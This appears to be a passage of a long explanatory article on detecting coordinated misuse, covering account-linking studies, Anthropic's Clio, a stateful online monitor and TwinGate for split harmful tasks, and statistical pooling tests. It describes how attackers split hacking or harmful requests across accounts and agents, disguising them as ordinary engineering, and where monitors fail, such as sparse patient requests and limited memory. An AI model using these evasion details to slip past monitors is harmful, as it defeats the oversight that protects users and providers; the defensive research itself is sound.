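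Finally, the investigator keeps only the strongest links, often the top 0.5% or 1%, groups the accounts that are still linked, directly or through other accounts, and inspects each group by hand. Pacheco and colleagues applied the method to five kinds of evidence on Twitter, including images, timing and account names. One group of six accounts had passed seven names among themselves, some supporting Donald Trump and some opposing him, apparently to raise money from both sides. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) reports a use of the method on hashtags, links, images and similar wording.

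Coordination alone does not establish deception. When Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, the largest group on one day had 404 members. All had posted through an app that sent tweets in favour of gun control on its users' behalf. Many customers of a legitimate AI writing app could look just as coordinated, because they all use a template written by the app's developer.

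### Tests against known operations

Researchers have checked the method against known cases using Twitter's archive of accounts suspended for state-backed operations. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used 49 million tweets from operations in six countries, along with tweets from ordinary users who discussed similar topics. Keeping only the strongest links worked poorly. With the thresholds from earlier studies, the average AUC was between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the kind of behaviour, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even with thresholds tuned using the correct labels, it was between 0.52 and 0.72.

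Ranking accounts by eigenvector centrality worked better. An account scores high on this measure if it is linked to many well-connected accounts, which means many weak similarities can outweigh a single strong one. Luceri and colleagues also combined five kinds of behaviour, linking two accounts if any of the five did, and the average AUC rose to 0.83.

The combination helped because operations use different methods. The network of accounts that shared the same links included 94% of the accounts in the Russian operations but only 44% in the Cuban one. The network based on rapid retweets of the same users included 34% of the Russian accounts and 71% of the Cuban ones. A provider that looked only for shared cards or only for synchronised requests would probably also miss many accounts in some operations.

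These scores may overstate how well the method works, because the dataset had at most 100 tweets from each ordinary user but the full history of each suspended account, and accounts that post more have more chances to overlap with others. In the Chinese data, the suspended accounts averaged about 2,700 tweets and the ordinary ones about 46. Another study, *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020), reports that accuracy fell on legitimate communities and on kinds of campaigns that were new to the detector.

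### How much similarity arises by chance?

Silva and colleagues measured how activity affects similarity by randomly reassigning hashtags among accounts, while keeping each account's activity and each hashtag's popularity about the same. The typical similarity was about 0.2 for two accounts with ten hashtag uses each, and above 0.9 for two accounts with 500 uses each. A fixed similarity threshold would therefore flag many busy accounts that are unrelated to one another.

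One way to test whether two accounts are coordinated is to compare their similarity with that of 100,000 random pairs of equally active accounts. The p-value is roughly the share of random pairs that are at least as similar as the real pair. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair, which is strong evidence of coordination, but above 0.9 for the busier pair, so the same similarity was no evidence of coordination there.

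Silva and colleagues multiplied the p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, then multiplied the results across all of an account's partners. Like the card and the sign-up time, these signals are not independent, so the product can rank accounts but isn't the probability that they are coordinated. This variant had an average AUC of about 0.75 on nine operations. It was almost perfect for one Venezuelan operation, but scored 0.34 for one of the Iranian ones, which is worse than guessing. These figures exclude about half of the accounts in the operations, which had too little activity for the method to score.

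Timing raises the same problem, since thousands of strangers may react to a news story within minutes. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) gives two matching actions less weight the further apart in time they are, instead of using a fixed time window. It also analyses each kind of action separately, so that a flood of irrelevant actions of one kind can't hide coordination in another.

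A later paper examines when a coordinated group is detectable at all. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, give each pair of accounts the score −ln(*p*) − 1, where *p* is the p-value for the timing of their shared actions. Independent pairs have an average score of zero. The signal strength μ is the average score within the coordinated group. For a fairly small group of *k* accounts among *n*, a practical test can detect the group if

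μ > √*n* ÷ (*k* − 1).

Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs a signal of about 1.0 to be detectable, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.13 for each pair. A group of 20 needs a signal of about 5.3, or a typical p-value of 0.002. The larger group is detectable even though no single pair looks unusual, because its 4,950 pairs all deviate slightly in the same direction. The smaller group has only 190 pairs, so each must be much more suspicious. The formula is an approximation for large populations and assumes that the scores of different pairs are independent.

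Iannucci and colleagues then measured the signal in 26 known operations and found that it depended heavily on how much shared timing they attributed to chance. When they treated almost any shared timing as suspicious, detection should have been easy in 84% of cases, where each case was one kind of action in one operation. When they allowed for everyone reacting to the same viral post, the figure fell to 36%.

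The method nearly always found an unusually dense group, whether or not it was the right one. Under one definition of chance, the theory predicted that six cases would be undetectable. The method found significant clustering in all six, but the accounts it picked out matched the real operation no better than a random selection would. A dense group on a provider's graph is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the accounts share an operator.

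Combining kinds of action also helped less than it should in theory. If *M* kinds carry equally strong and independent signals, the signal needed from each falls by a factor of √*M*. In practice, pairs of accounts that shared any actions typically overlapped in only one or two of the seven kinds. Detection often looked easier with the combined data, but the method recovered the operations less accurately than it did from single kinds with a strong signal. Luceri and colleagues' gain from combining evidence may not apply to every method.

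The simplest definitions of chance worked best for identifying the known operations. Iannucci and colleagues take this as a sign that the accounts in these datasets weren't matching their activity patterns to those of ordinary users. Twitter may have caught the operations that were easiest to catch. Operators can now also use language models to vary their messages. *TeleTwin* (2026) says these models make it easy to avoid surface signals, such as many accounts pushing the same content at once. It also cites an experiment in which bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy on a simulated botnet run by language models.

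### Linking accounts before judging their content

If wording is easy to vary, infrastructure and timing signals matter more. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Mathur, Liu and colleagues) describes a Google system for video platforms that combines these signals with a check of the content. The system targets networks of channels that mass-produce slightly different AI-generated spam videos.

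One part of the system groups accounts that probably have the same operator, using evidence such as how they use the API and when they are active. Another part looks for signs of mass production, such as templated stories and uploads faster than a person could manage. The system selects only groups that probably share an operator and also post a large amount of synthetic spam. Requiring both should keep it from selecting a lone creator who experiments with AI or a company that runs several ordinary channels. Software acts on the clear cases, and human reviewers decide the rest.

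When used to act automatically against one type of synthetic narrated video, the content check had a precision of 95% (95% of the videos it flagged were violations) and a recall of 83% (it flagged 83% of the violations). Mathur and colleagues don't give precision or recall for linking accounts. They report that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned, but that figure might leave out wrongly closed channels whose owners never complained.

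### What breaks the link between accounts and operators

Shared networks produce many false links between accounts. Cao and colleagues found a few network addresses that each served more than 100,000 Facebook users in a day. Weighting shared details by rarity largely solves this problem for a large university, because an address with so many users counts for almost nothing. It works less well for a firm with 30 employees, whose address is rare across the whole service. The staff may also share a payment card, a sign-up date and prompt templates written by a colleague. These overlaps look like independent evidence of a single operator, but they all arise because the staff work for the same firm.

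A company that lawfully resells access to AI models, or builds apps on them, creates a similar pattern on a larger scale. Requests from thousands of customers arrive through the same servers with the same instructions, and all switch to a new model when the company changes a setting. The model provider at least knows who the company is and could ask it to attach a separate identifier to each customer's requests.

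Unlawful operators also share suppliers. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, studied the apps that accounts in 43 Twitter operations used to post. They found 48 apps with nearly identical names, all beginning with "erased", in a dozen apparently unrelated campaigns from Mexico to China. The most likely explanation is that different operators rented the same service, but Pote and colleagues couldn't confirm this because the apps no longer exist. Adding app use to other evidence improved detection modestly but consistently. A shared tool can therefore help find suspicious accounts, but it may link them to a supplier rather than to the person behind the campaign.

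When an operator uses stolen credentials, the provider may correctly link the account to the operator and still punish the account's owner. Owners can also give an app access without knowing what it will do. Pote and colleagues connected a test account to an online game, and the game's app used it to follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts without any notification. SynchroTrap reduced the harm to owners by cancelling only actions that matched at least one action by every other account in the group. A provider that finds a stolen key in a campaign would likewise need to separate the thief's requests from the owner's.

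Proxy resellers undermine the assumption that each account has only one operator. Linking a reseller's accounts can identify the reseller, but not the customers behind the requests. Anthropic reports that these networks also spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms, where Anthropic may see different account details. In a graph of linked accounts, an account shared by several customers can also connect unrelated campaigns. If two operators with 100 accounts each also buy access through the same reseller account, all 201 accounts end up in one connected component.

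The provider can still close the reseller's accounts for breaking its terms. To find a particular customer's campaign, it would have to divide each account's traffic into streams that each seem to come from one person, then link those streams across accounts. The card and the sign-up time, which together raised the odds to 15 to 1 in the example, would no longer help, because they belong to the reseller. The provider would have to rely mainly on the content and timing of the requests.

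## How can related requests be found among millions of conversations?

When account details don't reveal who is behind a set of requests, the provider can still group conversations by meaning. Comparing every pair in detail would take too long, so the usual shortcut is to compute an embedding for each conversation and look for its nearest neighbours. Anthropic's Clio sorts conversations after they take place and leaves the decisions to people. Two research systems from 2026, an online monitor and TwinGate, are fast enough to refuse a request before the model answers.

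### Clio: sorting conversations after the fact

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts by summarizing each conversation. A model reads the conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user asked the assistant to do. For one of the fake residents, the answer might be "write a short comment against a new road in the voice of a local resident". The system also records simpler attributes, such as the language and the number of turns.

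The choice of question matters because conversations end up close together only if their answers are similar. A question about the topic would put the fake residents among the real ones who oppose the road, but one about the user's prompting style might separate them if the operator's program fills in the same template each time.

Clio then computes an embedding of each summary and groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard method. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, *k*. The program places *k* centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. With the two-number embeddings used earlier, the comment requests at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) would share a centre at (0.85, 0.15), and the cover letter at (0.1, 0.9) would belong to another cluster. For a large dataset, *k* can be many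 thousands.

Claude writes a title and a short description for each cluster, based on a sample of its summaries. It also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad headings, such as writing, and work down to a specific task. The analyst can also view the clusters on a map and colour each one by its size, its growth or the scores that safety classifiers gave its conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the summaries.

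To test Clio's sorting, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio grouped the chats into small clusters without knowing the topics, then assigned each cluster to the best-fitting topic. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlap between the harmful topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which had also made the artificial chats worse.

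People also checked Claude's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left some requests out. Claude usually kept the more harmful requests, which matter most when looking for misuse. Clio can therefore sort conversations by subject quite reliably, but these tests don't measure how many campaigns it would find, because the researchers didn't plant any in the data.

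Clio has nevertheless helped Anthropic find real groups of coordinated accounts. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and the company removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for one violation of that kind, but it removed these because they were acting together. Clio also flagged heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

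Several of these operations used formats that a search for matching text would have missed. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many accounts were involved or how long they had been active, so the cases show what kind of campaign Clio can find but not how quickly it can find one.

Before Anthropic bans any account found through a cluster, a few authorised employees read the conversations, because a cluster shows only that requests are similar. For these investigations, the company uses a separate version of Clio whose results staff can trace back to accounts, as Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains. The research version has stronger privacy protections, although *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack on them. One protection discards clusters with too few accounts, which could hide a small campaign in a safety investigation.

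Rare misuse is still hard to find. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for spotting a single example of extreme misuse, and a task split into four parts might appear as four ordinary conversations in unrelated clusters. Filtering the data first can help, because a pattern too small to stand out among a million general conversations may form its own cluster among a few thousand on one subject. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations about politics and voting, then ran Clio on only those. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited.

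Clusters can also expose the mistakes of single-conversation monitors. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The classifiers had missed many translations of sexually explicit text. They had also often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and job applications from genuine job seekers, the group in which a fake applicant would hide.

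Anthropic's 2025 description of Claude's safeguards says that it uses Clio to identify topics across many users, alongside classifiers that run during the conversation and hierarchical summarisation, which condenses one user's history into a report. Sumers and colleagues regard Clio and hierarchical summarisation as complementary. Summaries can also reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, Sumers and colleagues' summarisation system flagged attempts to buy precursors for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically cover them.

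People still make the final judgement in 2026. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how detection tools, staff and outside partners identify suspicious activity, investigators review it, and the company bans the accounts involved. Clio is also used for work unrelated to misuse. According to *Clio*, a page in an online guide to the system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic drew on Clio's clusters to generate 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of the model's preferences.

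### An online monitor that compares conversations as they arrive

A cluster that an analyst examines next week may be no use against hackers whose agents finish the job today. The system in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* therefore decides while the request is waiting. Its designers had in mind hacking tasks that an operator divides among AI agents on different accounts. Each new request goes through the following steps:

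1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1. This is an ordinary single-conversation monitor.
2. An embedding model computes an embedding of the same text.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. It adds the request to the most similar cluster and adjusts the centre, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough.
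4. It stores the request and its score with the cluster, leaving out duplicates and ranking the entries by suspicion.
5. If the request has a high score, or its cluster has accumulated enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads it together with the most suspicious earlier entries and decides whether to refuse it. Otherwise, the system allows the request.

The next request in a cluster goes to the language model for review when at least *k* earlier entries score above a minimum and the cluster's *k* highest scores add up to a set amount. Suppose *k* is 4, the minimum is 0.3 and the required total is 1.6, while a single request needs a score of 0.8 to attract attention. Four requests from different accounts with scores of 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 would each go unnoticed alone, but they total 1.70, so the next request in the cluster is reviewed. Because of the minimum, two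 fairly alarming requests can't trigger a review unless others support them.

The reviewing model is instructed to give more weight to related steps in different sessions than to repetition within a single session, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions software vulnerabilities or patches. A refusal affects only the current request, so the operator keeps any answers the agents have already received.

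Comparing requests with cluster centres makes the system practical to run. If each embedding has *d* numbers, comparing a new request with all *N* stored conversations takes about *d* × *N* multiplications, while comparing it with *M* centres takes about *d* × *M*. With a million stored conversations, 5,000 clusters and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, that means 5 million multiplications instead of a billion. Regrouping the entire history by comparing every pair of conversations would take about *d* × *N*², or a million billion.

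The shortcut loses some information because a cluster's centre is only an average. Two parts of one campaign can end up in different clusters. The final version of the monitor reduces this problem by collecting evidence from several nearby clusters and merging clusters that repeatedly attract the same conversations.

To test the monitor on a realistic campaign, the researchers gave difficult hacking exercises to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that couldn't solve any of them alone. It acted as a supervisor and passed pieces of the work to agents running the stronger GPT-5.2, describing each as ordinary engineering. With this help it solved about 37% of the exercises. Dividing the work among separate conversations also let the attack take more than twice as many actions as earlier kinds of attack before a standard monitor detected it.

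The benefit to the attacker depended on the supervisor. GLM-5, a more capable open-weight model, solved 90% of the exercises both alone and with disguised help from GPT-5.2.

To imitate a busy service, the researchers mixed the agents' conversations with recorded ones from coding agents and web assistants. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test with five different samples of harmless traffic. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it. Both the online monitor and the single-conversation monitor used GPT-4.1 mini to judge requests, so the comparison measures the value of memory.

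| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Online | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Single-conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Online | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Single-conversation, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

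Memory helped at every setting, especially when the goal was to catch most of the campaigns. To catch 85% of them at a ratio of 100 to 1, the single-conversation monitor wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless conversations as the online monitor. Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table would mean wrongly flagging about 400 of every 27,200 harmless conversations, which is a heavy burden for a large service.

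The online monitor also stopped campaigns earlier. Attackers completed about 25 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37 under a single-conversation monitor, on a measure that focuses on the slowest detections and counts a missed campaign at its full length. The comparison isn't entirely equal, because the single-conversation monitor ran at a setting that caught only 68.3% of campaigns, while the online monitor caught 85.0%.

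For about 99% of requests, the online monitor caused almost no more delay than a single-conversation monitor. The remaining requests had to wait for the second language model to read the collected evidence.

The researchers report that the online monitor's advantage narrows when there is much more harmless traffic. A likely reason is that each cluster then contains more harmless conversations with moderately suspicious scores, which make the campaign's requests harder for the second model to pick out. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred on a real service, so the published figures may be optimistic. The test also covered only hacking, under a policy that deliberately treated all the exercises as forbidden.

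In a two-month exercise, six people with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters found weaknesses that led to improvements. They also found that the monitor caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because attackers reused variants of the same approach across accounts.

### TwinGate: connecting requests that look unrelated

The online monitor can catch a campaign only if enough of its parts end up in the same neighbourhood. Conversations from agents working on one target are probably somewhat easier to group, since they may mention the same files and tools. The parts of a split question can be much further apart, as in the fake job application. A request for a script that goes through the folders on a computer might contribute to ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay, but an ordinary embedding would place it among harmless questions about scripts.

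In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used examples to train an embedding model to recognise such connections. TwinGate processes only the text of the requests, in one continuous stream from all users, without account names, network addresses or session records, so an operator gains nothing by changing accounts.

The researchers collected 8,681 harmful requests from existing safety tests and used three models to split them into parts. They kept a split only if each part passed as safe and the combined answers received the highest rating for harm. They also split 250,625 harmless tasks with the same three models, so that TwinGate couldn't succeed just by recognising how those models write. The data also included 603,842 standalone harmless requests. All parts of a task were kept together in either the training data or the test data, so TwinGate was tested on tasks it had not seen in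 training.

Training gives all parts of one harmful task the same label and moves their embeddings closer together. For part *i*, the training program tries to reduce

*L*ᵢ = −average over *p* of ln[exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ ÷ τ)].

Here *z*ᵢ is the embedding of part *i*, *p* runs over the other items with the same label, and *j* runs over every other request in the training batch, harmful or not. The product *z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ measures the similarity of two embeddings, and the constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the result.

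Suppose that, besides part *i*, a batch contains one other part of the same task and one harmless request, and that τ is 0.5. Before training, part *i* has a similarity of 0.2 to the other part and 0.6 to the harmless request. The fraction in brackets is then exp(0.4) ÷ [exp(0.4) + exp(1.2)], or 0.31, and *L*ᵢ is 1.17. If the program learns to treat the two parts as related despite their different wording, and the similarities change to 0.8 and 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.80 and *L*ᵢ falls to 0.22.

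Harmless requests appear only in the denominator of the fraction, so training pushes them away from the harmful parts but doesn't pull them towards one another. If it did, harmless requests about cooking, programming and everything else would crowd together and could end up near the harmful groups. Performance collapsed in a version that also pulled harmless requests together.

The original, unsplit request also helps during training. Two parts of a task may have little to do with each other, but each is related to the whole, so the whole can draw them together. TwinGate performed substantially worse when trained without the original requests. The test left them out because a provider facing a split task would never see them.

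TwinGate uses this trained encoder, the model that produces the embeddings, alongside a second one that still groups texts by their ordinary meaning. TwinGate uses the second encoder to check whether a new request is almost the same as an earlier one. If it is, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision, so a harmless question doesn't become suspicious just because many people ask it.

If the request is new, the trained encoder looks for the earlier request most likely to belong to the same harmful task. TwinGate blocks the new request if its similarity to the earlier one exceeds a threshold. The first part of a task normally gets through because there is no earlier part to match it with. In one test, TwinGate first blocked a request at part 2.65 of a task, on average. Requiring two earlier matches instead of one reduced recall from 77% to 73% and delayed the first block to part 3.40. With three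 matches, recall fell to 51%.

In the main test, TwinGate caught more than 76% of the harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A task counted as caught if TwinGate blocked at least one part. A monitor that looked for suspicious patterns in a fixed window of recent requests caught a fairly competitive share of the tasks, but it blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. Llama Guard and another single-request filter caught far fewer tasks than TwinGate at the same false-positive rate.

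Two further tests support the researchers' explanation for this result. Replacing the trained encoder with a larger one that hadn't learned to connect split tasks gave much worse results, so ordinary similarity was not enough. TwinGate also did almost as well on parts written by a splitting model whose work it hadn't seen in training. But the harmful tasks in all these tests came from the same four collections, which may not represent what operators will ask for.

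The harmless requests may also have made the test too easy, because they came from general collections of instructions rather than from people with legitimate reasons to ask for the same pieces as an attacker. In a later study led by the same researcher, Sun and colleagues tested adapted versions of both TwinGate and the online monitor on this harder problem. They found that neither stopped split tasks without unacceptable drawbacks when the provider couldn't link the accounts.

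The original TwinGate system reduced an automated attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%. Giving the attacker the complete trained encoder raised the rate to only 18%. TwinGate performed this well partly because the attacker kept trying, and each failed attempt also entered TwinGate's memory and made later parts easier to recognise. A patient operator who asks for few parts would leave less evidence.

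TwinGate is fast because its two encoders are small, with roughly 400 million parameters. It handled more than 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors, and 99% of decisions took less than 0.3 seconds. The larger filters handled about 200 per second on the same hardware. A provider could run TwinGate while the main model is reading the prompt, which would hide much of the delay from the user.

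Unlike the online monitor, TwinGate compares each request with its whole stored history. It can do this because it keeps the embeddings in the processors' memory, but that memory is limited. One processor with 40 gigabytes could search about 6 million requests quickly. At the 1,000 requests per second used in the test, its memory would fill up in 100 minutes.

TwinGate frees memory by merging similar old requests and discarding those that haven't matched anything recently. Sun and colleagues tested this with the parts of each task spread as far apart as possible in the traffic. Detection declined only slightly when the memory could hold 25% of all requests, but noticeably at 15% and badly at 10%. A provider that handles billions of requests would need a very large memory to keep a quarter of them for long.

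### Which campaigns each system suits

The systems differ in the evidence they need as well as in speed.

| System | When it can act | What it needs | Campaigns it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | After the conversations, once people have reviewed a cluster | Conversation text, and account records for enforcement | Many requests with a similar purpose or format |
| Online monitor | Before an answer, with almost no added delay for about 99% of requests | Conversation text, suspicion scores and a way to tell sessions apart | Related requests that each look slightly suspicious |
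| TwinGate | Before an answer, usually within 0.3 seconds | Request text and a training set of split harmful tasks | Split tasks similar to those in its training data |

Only Clio is well suited to finding the fake residents' requests. It would group them into a cluster, and an investigator could then check whether one operator ran the accounts. The online monitor would probably give every comment a suspicion score close to zero, so the cluster would never qualify for review, however large it became. TwinGate would probably allow the first comment and then repeat that decision for any comment that closely resembled it.

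The fake job applicant is hard for all three to detect. A few requests for a cover letter, a CV and interview practice wouldn't form a distinctive cluster among those of genuine applicants, and wouldn't look suspicious enough for the online monitor. TwinGate could in principle learn that the requests belong together, but this wouldn't separate the fake applicant from an honest one who makes the same requests. The live systems have a better chance of detecting a hacking project divided among agents, because some of the steps are unusual in ordinary work.

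The published results don't establish which live system is better. TwinGate's false-positive rate of under 0.2% is per request, while the online monitor's 1.47% is per conversation. If a harmless conversation has ten requests and each has an independent 0.2% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%, which would eliminate TwinGate's apparent advantage.

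The recall figures aren't directly comparable either. Both studies count a campaign as caught after one correct refusal, but the online monitor was tested on long hacking tasks, where each of the many actions gave it another chance to catch the campaign. TwinGate was tested on short requests covering many harmful subjects. The surrounding traffic also differed, which affects the results. To catch about 85% of campaigns, the online monitor had to accept more false positives at 100 to 1 than at 10 to 1.

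A single correct refusal can also come too late. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) say existing evaluations of monitors are non-standardised and hard to compare. They propose counting a detection only if it comes after the agent's first harmful commitment and before it completes the overall goal. They tested 17 monitor configurations on individual conversations. Their own monitors distinguished split harmful tasks from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95, but every monitor did poorly at flagging the harmful tasks within that period. The online monitor and TwinGate studies both measured how early detection came, but their figures can't be compared directly because one counted harmful steps by an agent and the other counted parts of a question.

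## Can a campaign show in overall traffic when no account stands out?

The online monitor and TwinGate both look for related requests, so they miss a campaign whose requests are too ordinary to connect. Such a campaign may still change the overall mix of traffic. If its accounts ask for a certain kind of answer slightly more often than other accounts do, the provider can count those requests and test whether the count exceeds its normal level by more than chance would explain.

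Password systems faced this problem earlier. A service can lock an account after three wrong guesses, but Herley and Schechter (2019) point out in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale* that this does little against an attacker who spreads guesses across many accounts. At a provider with hundreds of millions of accounts, the attacker can make millions or even billions of guesses without reaching the limit on any of them.

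### Pooling weak evidence

Suppose a feature, such as a request for complete reasoning, occurs in 1% of normal requests and 2% of a campaign's requests. The campaign has 2,000 accounts, which send 100 requests each. A typical campaign account would send two requests with the feature, compared with an average of one for an ordinary account sending the same number of requests. Two such requests don't make an account stand out, because about 26% of ordinary accounts would send two or more by chance.

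Together, the 2,000 accounts send 200,000 requests, and 4,000 of these have the feature instead of the expected 2,000. The standard deviation measures how much such a count typically differs from its expected value. For *N* independent requests that each have the feature with probability *p*, it is √(*Np*(1 − *p*)), which is about 44.5 here. The excess of 2,000 is therefore about 45 standard deviations, far more than chance could explain.

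But the provider doesn't know which 2,000 accounts to pool. If it counts the feature across a million accounts that send 100 requests each, it expects a million cases with a standard deviation of about 995. The same excess is then only two standard deviations. It raises the feature's share of traffic from 1% to 1.002%, and a news story or a new button in the app could easily change that share by more.

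| Accounts tested, including all 2,000 in the campaign | Expected cases | Excess | Excess in standard deviations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 45 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 14 |
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2 |

Choosing the right group therefore matters more than choosing the right test. The provider might group accounts by sign-up week, payment type or network, or cluster their requests by meaning. Even a group of 10,000 accounts that contains only half the campaign would show an excess of ten standard deviations. But a provider that tries many groups needs a higher threshold, since about one in 10,000 harmless groups will exceed 3.7 standard deviations by chance.

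The calculation also assumes that requests are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose one ordinary account in ten uses the feature in 10% of its requests and the others never use it. The average is still 1%, but the standard deviation is about three times as large, because the count depends on how many of these heavy users are in the group. The figure of 45 standard deviations falls to 14, and the figure of two falls to 0.6.

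### Detecting a campaign without finding its accounts

An excess in the total doesn't show which requests caused it. Herley and Schechter treat observed traffic as a mixture of clean and abusive traffic:

Observed = α × Clean + (1 − α) × Abuse,

where α is the clean share of all traffic and the other terms are how often a feature occurs in each kind. The odds that a request with the feature is abusive are then Observed ÷ (α × Clean) − 1. In the diluted example, that is 0.01002 ÷ (0.998 × 0.01) − 1, or about 1 to 250. Even a provider that was certain of the campaign's existence would learn almost nothing about an individual request from this feature.

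Klaus and Strimmer (2011), in *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, distinguish detection, which establishes that a signal is present, from identification, which also locates it. The standard model for comparing the two tasks comes from Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. Applied to accounts, it gives each of *n* accounts a score for how unusual its requests are. Ordinary accounts' scores average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. A fraction *n*^(−β) of the accounts belong to the campaign, and their scores average √(2*r* ln *n*). A larger β makes the campaign accounts rarer, and a larger *r* makes each one more unusual.

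For β between 1/2 and 3/4, detection is possible if

*r* > β − 1/2.

Finding nearly all of the campaign's accounts requires *r* > β, according to *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (2014).

With a million accounts and a β of 0.6, the campaign has about 250 accounts. Detecting the campaign requires *r* above 0.1, which corresponds to an average score of about 1.7 standard deviations. Finding its accounts requires *r* above 0.6, or about 4.1 standard deviations.

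Suppose the provider lists every account that scores above the campaign's average. If that average is 1.7, the list contains about 125 of the campaign's accounts and nearly 45,000 ordinary ones. If the average is 4.1, the list still contains about 125 of the campaign's accounts but only about 21 ordinary ones.

The provider can try to detect the weaker campaign with a test called Higher Criticism, which goes back to a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young researcher runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin's version does this at many significance levels and takes the largest result:

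HC = maximum over *a* of √*n* × (share of accounts significant at level *a* − *a*) ÷ √(*a*(1 − *a*)).

The provider doesn't have to know in advance how large the campaign is or how unusual its accounts are. A few very unusual accounts produce a surplus at strict significance levels, while a larger number of mildly unusual accounts produces one at looser levels.

The thresholds for *r* are large-sample limits, and a million accounts may be too few for them to hold. For a campaign of 250 accounts with an average score of 1.7, Donoho and Jin's analysis suggests looking for scores above about 3.4. About 337 ordinary accounts would exceed that by chance, give or take 18, and the campaign would add only 11.

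A somewhat larger campaign is much easier to detect. Suppose it has 1,000 accounts whose scores average 2 standard deviations above the mean. About 32 ordinary accounts would score above 4, give or take 6, and the campaign would add 23. Donoho and Jin (2015) simulated this case 100 times in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, and the test clearly separated populations with and without such a group.

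### Adding up small changes over time

A provider can also gain evidence by waiting. An excess of two standard deviations is weak evidence in one week, but much stronger if it recurs every week for two months. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of such excesses:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *Y*ₙ − μ − *k*).

Here *Y*ₙ is the latest count, μ is its normal average and *k* is an allowance for small fluctuations. In normal conditions, the rule subtracts more than it adds, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the average count rises by more than *k*, the total grows until it passes a threshold *H* and triggers an alarm.

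Javed and Paxson (*Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, 2013) used this rule to look for password guessing spread over many machines. They had eight years of login records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US research centre with about 4,000 staff and visitors. They first removed machines that had failed at least 20 times in an hour on one server without ever logging in, because a simple counter catches those. Then they counted the failures in each batch of 100 login attempts.

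Legitimate users failed about seven times per batch. Javed and Paxson wanted to detect a rise of ten, so they set *k* to 5 and *H* to 20. If attackers raise the count to 17, each batch adds 17 − 7 − 5 = 5 to the total, which passes 20 at the fifth batch. A single batch with 22 failures adds 10, but two normal batches bring the total back to zero.

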